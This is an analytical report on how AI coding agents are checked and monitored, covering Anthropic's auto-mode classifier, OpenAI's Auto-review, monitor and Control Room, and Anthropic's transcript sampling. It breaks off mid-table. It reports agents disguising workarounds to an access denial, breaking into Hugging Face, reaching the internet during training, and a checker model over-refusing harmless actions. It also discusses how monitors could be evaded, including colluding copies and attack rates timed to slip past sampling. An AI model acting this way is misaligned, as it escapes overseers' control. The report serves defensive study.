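Auto mode did much worse when two independent groups tested it on requests designed to make consent hard to judge. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests to delete branches, cancel computing jobs, restart services or remove stored files. In each case some targets were off limits, such as a colleague's jobs with similar names. Claude attempted 142 actions that affected a forbidden target, and 115 (81%) went through. Of these, 51 were file edits inside the project, which skip the classifier by design because developers can reverse edits to their code. But a project folder can also hold files that control running systems. The classifier checked the other 91 unsafe actions and let 64 (70%) through. It also blocked 32% of the safe actions it checked.

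Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict Anthropic's 17%. They tested the classifier on requests designed to be ambiguous, where the permitted and forbidden targets look almost alike. Ordinary work contains fewer such cases, though nobody has published how many.

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same 128 requests on newer versions of three coding agents. Claude Code's checker missed 13 of 24 out-of-scope actions and blocked 19 of 52 authorised ones, so it hardly distinguished the two. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions again, the checker missed 10 in one repeat and 16 in another, so the miss rate from any single run is unreliable.

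The checkers failed mostly because they could not enforce limits that nobody had stated. Across the three agents, 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions broke a rule that was not in the user's request or anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask the agent to delete old files for a range of tickets without saying that it should delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added a statement of the permitted scope to each request, Claude Code's misses fell from 67% to 8% and its false blocks from 42% to 2%, and few interventions improve both rates at once. The agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs with the scope stated.

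A stronger model was no substitute. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the checker, misses on the 24 actions fell from 10 to 1, but only because the model refused to carry out the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 harmless actions, false blocks rose from 23 to 134.

The researchers took their scope statements from the answer key, so these were complete and correct, whereas real users would forget things. People also disagree about what a request permits. In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), three volunteers judged whether office agents had authorisation for 106 proposed changes, and there was no clear majority for yes or no on 28 of them. Like the classifier, the volunteers had only the written task to go by. The user who wrote a request at least knows what they meant by it, which is a reason to value their judgement if they are paying attention.

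### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To find out how attentive people are to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew that the study was evaluating them but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and no dangerous command ran. The researchers also gave the commands to auto mode's classifier.

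The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier caught 937, or 89.0%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers refused 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining counts follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
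| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using the classifier and also asking a person about every command would catch 943 of the 1,053, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. The testers caught 6 of the 116 commands the classifier missed. If their mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, they should have caught 13.6% of them, or about 16. These commands were apparently harder for people as well, so the second check added even less than its low catch rate would suggest.

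Having a person review every prompt would also take a lot of time. If each session has 50 prompts and the person spends five seconds on each, reviewing 1,053 sessions takes 73 hours, or about 12 hours for each extra dangerous command caught. Every session in the experiment contained a dangerous command. If only one in a hundred did, each extra catch would take more than 1,200 hours.

The testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Turan had to assume a decline of this kind to simulate reviewer fatigue, and these tests measured one. The measured decline may exaggerate the effect of fatigue, though, because people who approve without reading get through more prompts. Unless the vendor controlled for this, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who were careless from the start.

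Even fresh testers missed about five out of six dangerous commands, so fatigue explains only part of the failure. From the beginning, people seem to have treated the prompt as something to click through.

### How far the results can be trusted

Anthropic sells Claude Code, benefits when its agents run longer without interruption, and designed the comparison. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is much too wide to be chance, but the design could have widened it. The testers worked in an environment set up for the study, where a destructive command threatened nothing of their own. A developer who sees a command that would wipe their company's database has more reason to stop, and is more likely to recognise the database's name. However, people who know they are being evaluated may be more careful than usual, which could have narrowed the gap.

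The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands the classifier caught. A checker that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-positive rate for the same version of the classifier. Anthropic's false-positive rate of 0.4% dates from March, before it changed the model and added rules. The dangerous commands in the experiment were also meant to be obvious, whereas the hardest cases in the March tests were dangerous only because the user hadn't quite agreed to them. The 89% and the earlier 83% therefore measure different things, so the increase isn't evidence that the classifier improved.

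In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a commentary on Anthropic's announcement, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts that a classifier is better than asking people to click OK every few steps. He points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and asks for more independent confirmation, especially of the claim that auto mode resists planted instructions. That claim rests on a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, in which none of 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of such attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks at all, and at that rate 720 attacks would produce fewer than one success on average. The models were evidently hard to hijack in this test even without auto mode, so the result is almost no evidence of what the classifier contributes.

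Another outside test is more informative about the classifier itself. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of those that succeeded. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the classifier's miss rate across the attacks, including a set Anthropic never saw, fell from 12% to 7%. Apollo built the attacks to find weak points, so these figures aren't estimates of the miss rate in ordinary use.

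Anthropic also compared the two modes in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to such use of their data. A model then graded how much harm the agent did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested (comparable to deleting rows from a live database, or worse) appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

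These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose each mode had 100,000 sessions, serious harm occurred in 63 of them, and the systems flagged all 63. If they flagged 1,000 manual sessions in total, the share would be 6.3%. If they flagged 2,625 auto mode sessions in total, perhaps because those run longer and give the systems more to flag, the share would be 2.4%. Auto mode would look safer even though the two modes were equally safe.

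Users also chose their own mode, and some, including two of the engineers Vorwerck interviewed, choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. If many others do too, sessions with manual approval will contain more serious accidents however well people review the commands. The field data fit the claim that auto mode is safer, but only weakly support it. The experiment with testers is better evidence because it compared the two on the same commands.

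### Prompts, plans and production

Users are more selective when Claude Code draws up a plan and asks for approval before it changes anything. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of these plans, compared with 3% of requests to approve a single action.

Part of the difference arises because rejecting a plan is the normal way to revise it, since the same option lets the user tell Claude what to change. Many of the 39% probably disliked the approach and saw no danger in it. Still, people evidently read plans and have opinions about them. Unlike a shell command in the middle of a task, a plan is in ordinary language, comes up once per task, and concerns what the user wants, which the user knows better than any classifier.

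This suggests asking people to approve the plan and leaving most individual commands to software. Yang and colleagues' findings also support this, because their checkers lacked only a sentence or two about which targets the agent could touch, and a user could supply that while approving a plan. Users could put limits that apply to every task in the project's standing instructions, which the classifier also reads. Such scope statements would address the misjudged consent behind most of Anthropic's misses, though no one has yet tested this with statements written by ordinary users.

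An agent may depart from an approved plan, so its actions still have to be compared with the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite the finding by Dhanorkar and colleagues that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do.

Mitchell and colleagues respond to approval fatigue differently, arguing that developers should design agents around what a reviewer needs and give this the same priority as the agent's abilities. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer", because routine approvals encourage quick, habitual judgement and people who delegate their work gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge it. If developers then use those approvals to train or evaluate the agent, it learns to produce plans and summaries that tired people will accept.

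They propose, among other things, that an agent should finish a logical unit of work before presenting it for review, so that the reviewer can judge related actions together. Before a consequential step, the agent could offer several options, since a single recommendation encourages the reviewer to approve it. Reviewers could write down their own view before they see the agent's. Employers could schedule breaks, rotate reviewers between tasks, and plant errors to see whether reviewers still catch them. Reviewers who miss one would get a rest or more training.

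One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that authorising an agent's actions in a plan already under way is harder than assessing search results. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They partly agree, but note that explanations can be wrong, can bias the reader towards the agent's view, and do nothing about overlong shifts. They also concede that users may dislike tools that make them think harder, and that monitoring reviewers' attention is a form of workplace surveillance.

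The tester experiment supports their diagnosis better than their remedies. Breaks and rotation could at best keep reviewers at their early level of 17%. But the experiment tested only the existing prompts, which show one command at a time with a button to approve it. It can't show how well people would review batches or choose among options, and Mitchell and colleagues give no measurements of this for agents either. A fair comparison would set auto mode against the best human review anyone can design. Batches also have a limit, because reviewing a finished unit of work comes too late to prevent any irreversible action in it.

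Mitchell and colleagues' argument does point to a weakness in auto mode's escalation. They cite Bainbridge, who wrote in 1983 that automation leaves operators least prepared when they are most needed. A developer who gets a prompt after three blocks in a row may have been away from the session for hours. The agent chose the command and the classifier blocked it, so it is likely to be harder to judge than the routine requests that auto mode eliminated. A useful prompt would have to show the command and explain what the agent was trying to do and why the classifier blocked it.

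Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems that customers depend on) themselves. This advice seems odd if people catch 13.6% of dangerous commands, especially because the user's review replaces the classifier's. Manual mode doesn't use the classifier, and in auto mode an ask rule prompts the user before the action would reach it. The user's review is therefore an improvement only if it catches more dangerous actions than the classifier would have, somewhere above 80% or 90%.

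That may be realistic for a few important commands, though it clearly wasn't for fifty routine ones. The owner of a system knows which database is live and what they agreed to, and can take several minutes to check a change that happens twice a week. The engineers in Vorwerck's interviews divide the work this way. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at Gusto, leaves auto mode when a session touches production systems and verifies each tool call by hand. Kai Zhou, at the self-driving company Nuro, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads every code review that Claude writes in his name before it goes out. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, Evan Magnussen has set auto mode not to approve emails or chat messages to other people.

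## OpenAI: a reviewer before the action and a monitor after it

OpenAI also uses a model to replace most of the permission prompts in Codex, its coding agent. This feature, Auto-review, checks certain actions before they run. OpenAI uses a monitor to read its own staff's coding sessions after they end, including the many actions that never go to Auto-review.

### What goes to the reviewer

Claude Code's classifier reads most shell commands, whereas most commands in Codex run unreviewed inside a sandbox. By default, Codex can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but it has no network access. Any action beyond these limits used to need the user's approval. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that these requests were often mundane, such as network calls or short Python scripts.

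Like Claude Code users, Codex users found ways to avoid the prompts. Some switched to a mode with no sandbox. A "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which is close to allowing everything, since a Python script can do almost anything. One person's settings always permitted a command that starts a second copy of Codex without restrictions.

In April 2026, OpenAI released Auto-review, a Codex feature that has a separate model review the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists what triggers a review: commands that ask for extra permissions, blocked network requests, edits outside the allowed folders, some calls to outside tools, and visits to new websites. Requests to control a desktop application still go to the user.

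Whether an action goes to the reviewer depends on what it reaches, regardless of how much harm it could do. A harmless request to google.com goes to the reviewer, but deleting a week of unsaved work in the project folder may not. The advantage is that software can enforce the boundary without understanding the command, so this part of the system doesn't depend on a model's judgement.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant tool calls and their results, and the exact request, but not the agent's private reasoning. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, it reads tool results, so it has a better chance of telling whether a job number came from a list of the user's own jobs. It is also more exposed to instructions planted in a file or web page. Only a test of both designs on the same actions could show which effect matters more.

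When the reviewer denies a request, it gives a reason, and Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex ends the turn after three denials in a row, or after ten in the last fifty reviews. If the reviewer wrongly denied 1% of requests, fifty reviews would contain an average of 0.5 false denials, so ten denials would almost certainly mean something was wrong. But as with Claude Code, an agent whose bad requests mostly get approved won't reach the limit.

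A user who disagrees with a denial can approve that exact action for one retry. The reviewer considers this approval but can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

### Ten thousand actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the system with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Ran inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
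| Reviewer approved | 713 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent found a safer way | 4 |
| Reviewer denied, and the agent stopped to ask the user | 3 |

Manual approval would have interrupted someone for all 720 requests to leave the sandbox, but Auto-review did so for only 3, or 240 times fewer (OpenAI's figure is "roughly 200x"). At the *TraceLab* average of 101 tool calls per session, 10,000 actions are about 99 sessions, so users would go from about seven prompts per session to one every 33 sessions. At ten seconds each, 720 prompts would take two hours, while the remaining three would take 15 minutes even at five minutes each. These ratios depend on the work and on how the user has set up the sandbox.

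In a sample of internal sessions from March 2026, the reviewer approved 99.1% of the requests that users had approved. This is mainly a measure of convenience, since it shows that the reviewer rarely blocks what a user would have allowed. A reviewer that approved everything would score 100%. The figure is also an imperfect measure of false positives, because OpenAI says that users sometimes approve commands without understanding them. Some of the 0.9% that the reviewer did not approve may have been real dangers that the users missed.

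A 99% approval rate is compatible with very different numbers of missed dangers. If the reviewer denies $D$ actions, all of them truly bad, and its recall is $R$, then the number of bad actions it approves is

$$\text{missed} = D \times \frac{1-R}{R}.$$

If all seven denials in the snapshot were correct, the reviewer would have approved fewer than one bad action at a recall of 90%, 7 at 50% and 28 at 20%. The approval rate is 99% in every case. If some of the denials were false alarms, the reviewer would have missed fewer bad actions at each level of recall, but calculating how many still requires knowing the recall.

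### Recall on synthetic dangers

Dangerous requests are too rare to measure recall well on ordinary traffic. If 1 request in 1,000 is dangerous, collecting 100 dangerous cases would take about 100,000 requests, or 1.4 million actions at the snapshot's rate, and someone would have to judge every request carefully. Trębacz and colleagues therefore used a mix of existing tests and synthetic cases.

| Test | Share caught |
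|---|---|
| Overeager actions, such as unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations | 90.3% |
| Prompt injection, in which planted text tries to make the agent run outside code, leak secrets or upload data | 99.3% |
| The hard version of MonitoringBench, a test that uses whole sessions | 96.1% |

The prompt-injection figure covers only those three kinds of attack. When the researchers included destructive deletions and data tampering, recall fell to 90.2%. They say the reviewer allowed the missed cases mostly because it judged them not serious enough, and that researchers often agreed with it. If so, part of the gap reflects disagreement about labels. On MonitoringBench, a session counts as caught if the reviewer would reject any action in it, even if an earlier action had already done the damage.

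Researchers can make as many synthetic cases as they need, but someone deliberately writing a dangerous request may make the danger too easy to recognise. Claude Code's classifier did much worse on Ji and colleagues' deliberately ambiguous requests than in Anthropic's own tests. Auto-review also has to interpret ambiguous requests, because it approves some risky actions if the user explicitly asked for them, so its recall on vague requests could be well below 90%.

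OpenAI warns against treating Auto-review as a guarantee. Its human and automated testers found cases where they could mislead the reviewer into approving commands. OpenAI is fixing these, but it doesn't expect this kind of system ever to provide certainty.

### Harm inside the sandbox

Trębacz and colleagues also caution that Auto-review does not defend against a model that is strategically hiding its intentions. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or act "in ways Auto-review never sees" inside the sandbox, where 93% of actions in the snapshot took place.

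Code written inside a sandbox is usually used outside it. An agent could remove a security check from a program without leaving the project folder, and the harm would begin when someone installed that program on a live system. If the agent asked for network access to upload its finished work, the reviewer could notice the missing check. But the request would be for an ordinary upload that the user probably wanted, and the reviewer would see only a compact version of the transcript.

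The size of the sandbox also affects how many requests the reviewer gets. When too many of them are mundane, OpenAI advises users to add specific folders to the sandbox or write narrow command rules. If half of the 720 requests in the snapshot were for the same harmless test command, a rule allowing that exact command would halve the reviews at little risk. A rule allowing everything that begins with "python" might eliminate as many reviews, but it would let the agent run almost any program outside the sandbox without review.

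### Reading the session afterwards

The monitor that OpenAI described in March 2026 covers actions inside the sandbox too. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), it reads the full conversation, including tool calls, their results and the agent's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out as it works. The monitor, which ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews each session within 30 minutes of its end, assigns a category and a severity level, and alerts staff to suspicious cases. Human reviewers do not see employees' other sessions.

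The 30 minutes begin only when the session ends. If an agent leaks a file in the first minute of a three-hour session, the alert may come almost three and a half hours after the leak. OpenAI acknowledges that a faster monitor would be more useful for security and says it could eventually check actions before they run.

In one case, an agent got an "access is denied" error and tried several ways around the restriction, some of them disguised, before it settled on an approach that followed the rules. Someone who looked only at the result might have found nothing wrong. OpenAI investigated and found that its own standing instructions to the agent had encouraged this behaviour. Rewriting them made similar incidents less common but did not eliminate them. Auto-review might have blocked some of the attempts, but reading the session let OpenAI fix a cause that also affected other sessions.

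### Five months of alerts

The monitor processed tens of millions of sessions in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming, in which a model consistently pursues hidden aims.

Five months is about 22 weeks, so staff received about 46 moderate alerts a week. At half an hour each, these would take 23 hours, a little over half of one person's working week. If "tens of millions" means 20 million, the monitor processed about 920,000 sessions a week. At ten minutes per session, human review would take about 153,000 hours a week, which would require about 3,800 full-time reviewers.

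On the same assumption, the monitor raised a moderate alert in about 1 session in 20,000. Even if all of these alerts were false, the false-positive rate would be only 0.005% per session, which explains how so few people can handle them. The rate could be this low because the monitor is accurate or because it rarely raises an alarm, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts.

The absence of top-level alerts has the same problem. If a share $p$ of sessions contains scheming and the monitor catches a share $R$ of those, the chance of no alerts in $n$ independent sessions is $(1-pR)^n$. The largest $p$ for which this chance is still at least 5% is approximately

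$$p = \frac{3}{nR}.$$

With 20 million sessions and a perfect monitor, the result would rule out more than about 3 cases of scheming, at 95% confidence. If the monitor's recall were 10%, the result would be compatible with up to about 30 cases, and if it were 1%, up to about 300. A scheming model has a reason to hide it, so recall may be much lower for scheming than for ordinary overreach.

OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure the monitor's miss rate on open-ended real traffic. The monitor achieved a perfect score in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI notes that this test is easier than real use in several respects.

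It also reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, and others that they hadn't. This is encouraging but a weak test of recall, because employees tend to report the misbehaviour that is easiest to notice. Suppose there were 200 bad sessions, 40 obvious and 160 subtle, and the monitor caught all the obvious ones and a quarter of the subtle ones. Its recall would be only 40% (80 of 200), but if employees reported only obvious cases, it would still have flagged every case they reported.

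The number of reports also matters, because if there were only ten, a monitor that caught 74% of such cases would still have a 5% chance of catching them all. A better test would use planted cases of varying difficulty, or have people carefully read sessions that the monitor had passed.

Less than 0.1% of the coding traffic was outside the monitor's coverage, mainly in custom or local setups. If the same share of sessions was uncovered, that could be up to 20,000 sessions, or 20 times the number of conversations with moderate alerts. These sessions may also be riskier than average if custom setups give agents unusual permissions.

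### A model that monitors its own kind

GPT-5.4 Thinking was one of OpenAI's most powerful models in March, so the monitor may often have read sessions by copies of itself. Critics objected that if the model began to scheme, the copy acting as monitor might decide not to report it. Even if neither copy intends to deceive, both are likely to miss the same problems. Two monitors that each catch 90% of bad sessions would together catch 99% if their errors were independent, but only 90% if they missed the same sessions.

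One of the monitor's developers agreed that OpenAI needs to watch for collusion and measure it, but argued that on balance it makes sense to rely mainly on the most powerful models. OpenAI also runs several monitors over each session, including older models. The developer said the main misbehaviour OpenAI finds is an obsession with completing the task, or seeming to complete it, which doesn't require a long-term plan.

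This is a good reply to concerns about overreach. A model that takes shortcuts to finish its own task has no obvious reason to cover up another copy's shortcuts, and Trębacz and colleagues found that more powerful models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions. The reply is weaker against scheming, because the evidence that models aren't scheming comes partly from monitors that might be colluding. Older models are useful if they make different mistakes, but OpenAI trained them too, so their mistakes may not be independent. A direct test would plant the same misbehaviour in sessions run by the monitor's own model and by a different model, then compare how often the monitor flagged each.

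The monitor also relies on the chain of thought, which Auto-review doesn't read. Fortune (2026) noted in August that research, including Anthropic's, has found that this written reasoning doesn't always reflect a model's real motives. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI replied that the company had designed its training to minimise the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. In September, however, Fortune (2026) reported Pachocki's warning that chain-of-thought monitoring was becoming less effective as models advanced. The monitor's results from early 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how well the method works on later models.

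### From an alert to a halt

In July 2026, OpenAI agents undergoing a security evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published the following month, explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on internal deployments and on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for its frontier models. It had not monitored every training run or other model use that involved tools. The March figure of 99.9% coverage applied only to internal coding traffic, so some other agents could have had no monitor.

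The new system works in stages. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every *token*, the word or part of a word that a model produces at each step. They pass possible problems to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. This saves computing power because the more powerful investigators read only a small part of the traffic. But if each stage sees only the cases that the previous one passes on, the system misses any bad case that a single stage misses. Three stages that each catch 95% of the bad cases they receive would together catch about 86%.

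OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of running the models it covers. If monitoring covered half of OpenAI's model use, the total cost would rise by 10%. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not bill customers for the monitoring.

For likely violations of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, so they should pause it even if they are still unsure. Under the March arrangement, the session had already ended before anyone looked. The new rule also makes false alarms more disruptive, since one that is hard to investigate can hold up a training run.

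OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes four automated layers followed by a human response. OpenAI tests them on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. Unlike agreement with employees' reports, these tests can provide evidence about misses.

In an incident on 20 September, detection was much faster than the response. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, an agent in training gained limited internet access through a configuration error and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but stopping the job took two and a half hours, long enough for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 900 actions.

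In November OpenAI announced a system that can stop such jobs much faster. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes it as a central system that tracks the company's research workloads, including training and evaluation, and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains the steps. The monitor sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be stopped. The next time that job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and blocks the request if it doesn't. This can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time. OpenAI is working to shorten the delay.

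If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers until the service returns. An agent therefore can't keep running by disabling the system, although an ordinary fault could halt a lot of legitimate research. Researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program, because the refusal happens where the model runs. But cutting off the model doesn't necessarily stop a command the agent has already started.

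The 35 seconds also exclude the time needed to detect a problem and decide what to do. Control Room alone would have saved nearly all of the two and a half hours in September if staff spent that time trying to stop the job, but little if they spent most of it deciding. Control Room and the 30-minute rule together would have stopped the agent within about 49 minutes of its first contact with the chatbot. OpenAI has since removed the human decision in such cases. When the monitor detects that a model in a research environment has reached the internet, the system automatically stops the job and calls the security team.

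According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, the company depends mostly on isolation and monitoring during research. Isolation protects much less once employees start using a model in their daily work, because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. As 日本時事新聞 reports, OpenAI now generally requires employees who use Codex to have Auto-review switched on, and monitors all internal use of models with tools.

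Companies that use Codex can turn on Auto-review, but the monitor of internal coding agents covers only OpenAI's staff. Codex saves Auto-review's session transcripts on the user's computer by default, and OpenAI suggests having Codex analyse them before changing any permissions. A company could use these transcripts for its own spot checks, though it would have to decide how many to read and find someone to read them.

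## Anthropic: sampling the transcripts of its internal agents

Anthropic has explained how it makes both decisions for the agents its own staff use. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April, gives the share of each kind of traffic that the company's monitors read, how often they flag something, and how many transcripts people read each week. The document assesses whether Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, might damage the company's systems or research of its own accord. Staff were using the model heavily as an autonomous agent, sometimes on tasks that took a day.

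Anthropic calls this monitoring *offline* because it happens after the agent has acted. It can't prevent the harm it detects, so Anthropic relies on it mainly where staff can undo the damage, or where catching a small misdeed would help them prevent a larger one.

### Two monitors and five sampling rates

The unit of sampling is an *exchange*, which is one prompt to the model and the *completion* that the model writes in reply. An agent's session consists of many exchanges, and each prompt normally contains the record of the session up to that point. One monitor reads only completions, including any *extended thinking*, the reasoning that the model writes before it answers. The other monitor reads the prompt as well. In April both ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and covered most internal users, at these rates:

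| Traffic | Monitor | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Completions with extended thinking, from the most common agent tools | Completion only | 100% |
| Other completions with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Completion only | 5% |
| Exchanges that contain an action, from the most common agent tools | Prompt and completion | 25% |
| Other internal API traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and completion | 0.2% |
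| All traffic, in addition to the above | Prompt and completion | 0.02% |
| Anything the completion-only monitor flags | Prompt and completion | 100% |

Cost is a likely reason the second monitor reads only a quarter of actions from common tools. Suppose a session has 100 exchanges that each add 2,000 tokens to the record. A monitor that reads each addition once reads 200,000 tokens. A monitor that rereads the whole record at every exchange reads about 10 million, and still reads about 2.5 million if it does so at only 25% of exchanges.

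Because each prompt repeats the earlier steps, a 25% sample of exchanges covers much more than 25% of the work. In a session with ten exchanges that contain actions, the second monitor has a 94% chance of reading at least one of them. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the chance is only 2%. Anthropic says the second monitor covers most prompts from the common agent tools.

These rates follow risk only roughly. It makes sense to check exchanges with actions more often than ordinary conversation, but the gap between 25% and 0.2% depends on which software runs the agent, not on what the agent can do. The second monitor reads an agent's actions 125 times less often if the agent uses a researcher's own script than if it uses a common tool, even when both give access to the same computing cluster. Much of the traffic in the 0.2% class may be harmless bulk work such as generating data, and a small share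 of a very large volume can still be a lot of exchanges. But an agent is also most likely to have unusual permissions when it runs from a custom script, and OpenAI's small gap in coverage was mainly in such setups.

### The chance of catching a behaviour

Suppose an agent does something bad $k$ times. Each occurrence has a chance $s$ of falling into the sample, where $s$ is the sampling rate. If it does, the monitor flags it with probability $r$, the recall. The chance of catching any one occurrence is therefore $sr$, and the chance of missing it is $1 - sr$. If the occurrences are independent, the monitor misses all of them with probability $(1-sr)^k$, so

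$$\text{chance of at least one flag} = 1 - (1 - sr)^k.$$

With a recall of 87%, the formula gives:

| Sampling rate | 1 occurrence | 10 occurrences | 100 occurrences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 87% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 25% | 22% | 91% | over 99% |
| 5% | 4% | 36% | 99% |
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 16% |
| 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.7% |

A 25% sample will therefore probably miss a single event but catch behaviour that recurs often. For a 95% chance of at least one flag, the behaviour would have to occur 13 times at a sampling rate of 25%, about 1,700 times at 0.2%, and about 17,000 times at 0.02%.

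For the most common tools, 22% often understates the chance of catching a single occurrence, because the completion-only monitor also reads every completion that includes extended thinking. In Anthropic's tests, that monitor flagged 72% of synthetic completions in which a model reasoned towards misconduct. If the two monitors' errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them flags a single occurrence is $1 - (1-0.72)(1-0.22) = 78\%$. In other traffic with extended thinking and tool use, the 5% sample of completions raises the chance of catching ten occurrences from under 2% to about 32%.

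The lower figures apply when the agent's thinking does not reveal the problem. An agent that knowingly works around a restriction will often write about doing so, but one that deletes the wrong files by mistake may write only that it is cleaning up. The second monitor then has to detect from the record that the files belonged to somebody else.

The recall of 87% comes from a set of internal test transcripts, to which Anthropic added 200,000 tokens of harmless material to imitate a long session. The set includes five transcripts that people produced in an exercise, seven real ones in which an agent had been reckless or created a security risk, and some synthetic ones. Without the added material, the monitor flagged all the exercise and synthetic transcripts and 5 of the 7 real ones. The real transcripts most resemble the accidents that staff would want to hear about, and 5 out of 7 is compatible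 with a recall between 36% and 92%. Recall on most of Anthropic's other test sets was between 63% and 97%. A staff member of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the pipeline and found several, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

### Where the formula misleads

Ten occurrences often have a single cause, such as ten agents following the same faulty instructions. A monitor that misses one will probably miss the others too. In the extreme case, it always detects 87% of the kinds of bad behaviour and never detects the other 13%. A 25% sample then catches at least one of the ten occurrences with probability $0.87 \times (1 - 0.75^{10}) = 82\%$ instead of 91%, and further occurrences cannot raise this above 87%.

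The formula can also be too pessimistic, because one sampled exchange can reveal earlier actions. Suppose an agent deletes something at exchange 20 of a session of 100. Any of the 81 exchanges from that point on would show the deletion to a monitor that reads prompts. Even at a sampling rate of 0.2%, the sample has a 15% chance of including at least one of them, compared with a 0.2% chance of including exchange 20 itself. This helps only if the session continues, the record still contains the deletion, and the monitor notices it among everything else. Claude Code condenses long conversations, so an early action may be missing from later prompts.

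The protection a sample gives depends heavily on how often the behaviour occurs. Anthropic argues that a model that deliberately attacked the company's systems would probably do so more than once. Even if a model chose its attack rate to maximise the chance of exactly one attack, it would more likely than not make either none or at least two.

The arithmetic is correct. With $n$ independent opportunities, an attack rate of $1/n$ maximizes the chance of exactly one attack. For large $n$, this rate gives a 37% chance of no attack, a 37% chance of exactly one, and a 26% chance of two or more. But monitoring doesn't need to catch a model that never attacks. If a model with this rate attacks at all, there is a 58% chance that it does so only once, so the argument is weaker than it seems for a model that sets its attack rate this carefully.

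Anthropic argues more convincingly that Mythos Preview probably couldn't set its rate of attack so precisely. At five times that rate, a model that attacks at all has only about a 3% chance of attacking just once. Anthropic also makes an exception for attacks whose first step changes the model's weights or prompts in a way that discourages later ones.

This reasoning doesn't apply to accidents. A mass deletion may happen only once, in circumstances that don't recur, and a 25% sample could easily miss it unless the session continues long enough for the deletion to appear in later prompts.

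### From 100,000 exchanges to 50 transcripts

In April, the monitor that reads prompts flagged about 1% of the internal traffic it checked, and the completion-only monitor flagged 1.2%. A second automated stage filters out common kinds of false positive, removing 95% of the prompt-reading monitor's flags. Software summarises what remains and sends the most concerning actions to researchers in *AI control*, the study of how to use AI systems safely even if they try to evade oversight. The researchers read about 50 transcripts a week and pass on those that need more investigation.

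Anthropic doesn't give its total volume, but an invented one shows how the steps fit together. Suppose the prompt-reading monitor checks 100,000 exchanges in a week, and each flag comes from a different session:

| Step | Cases left |
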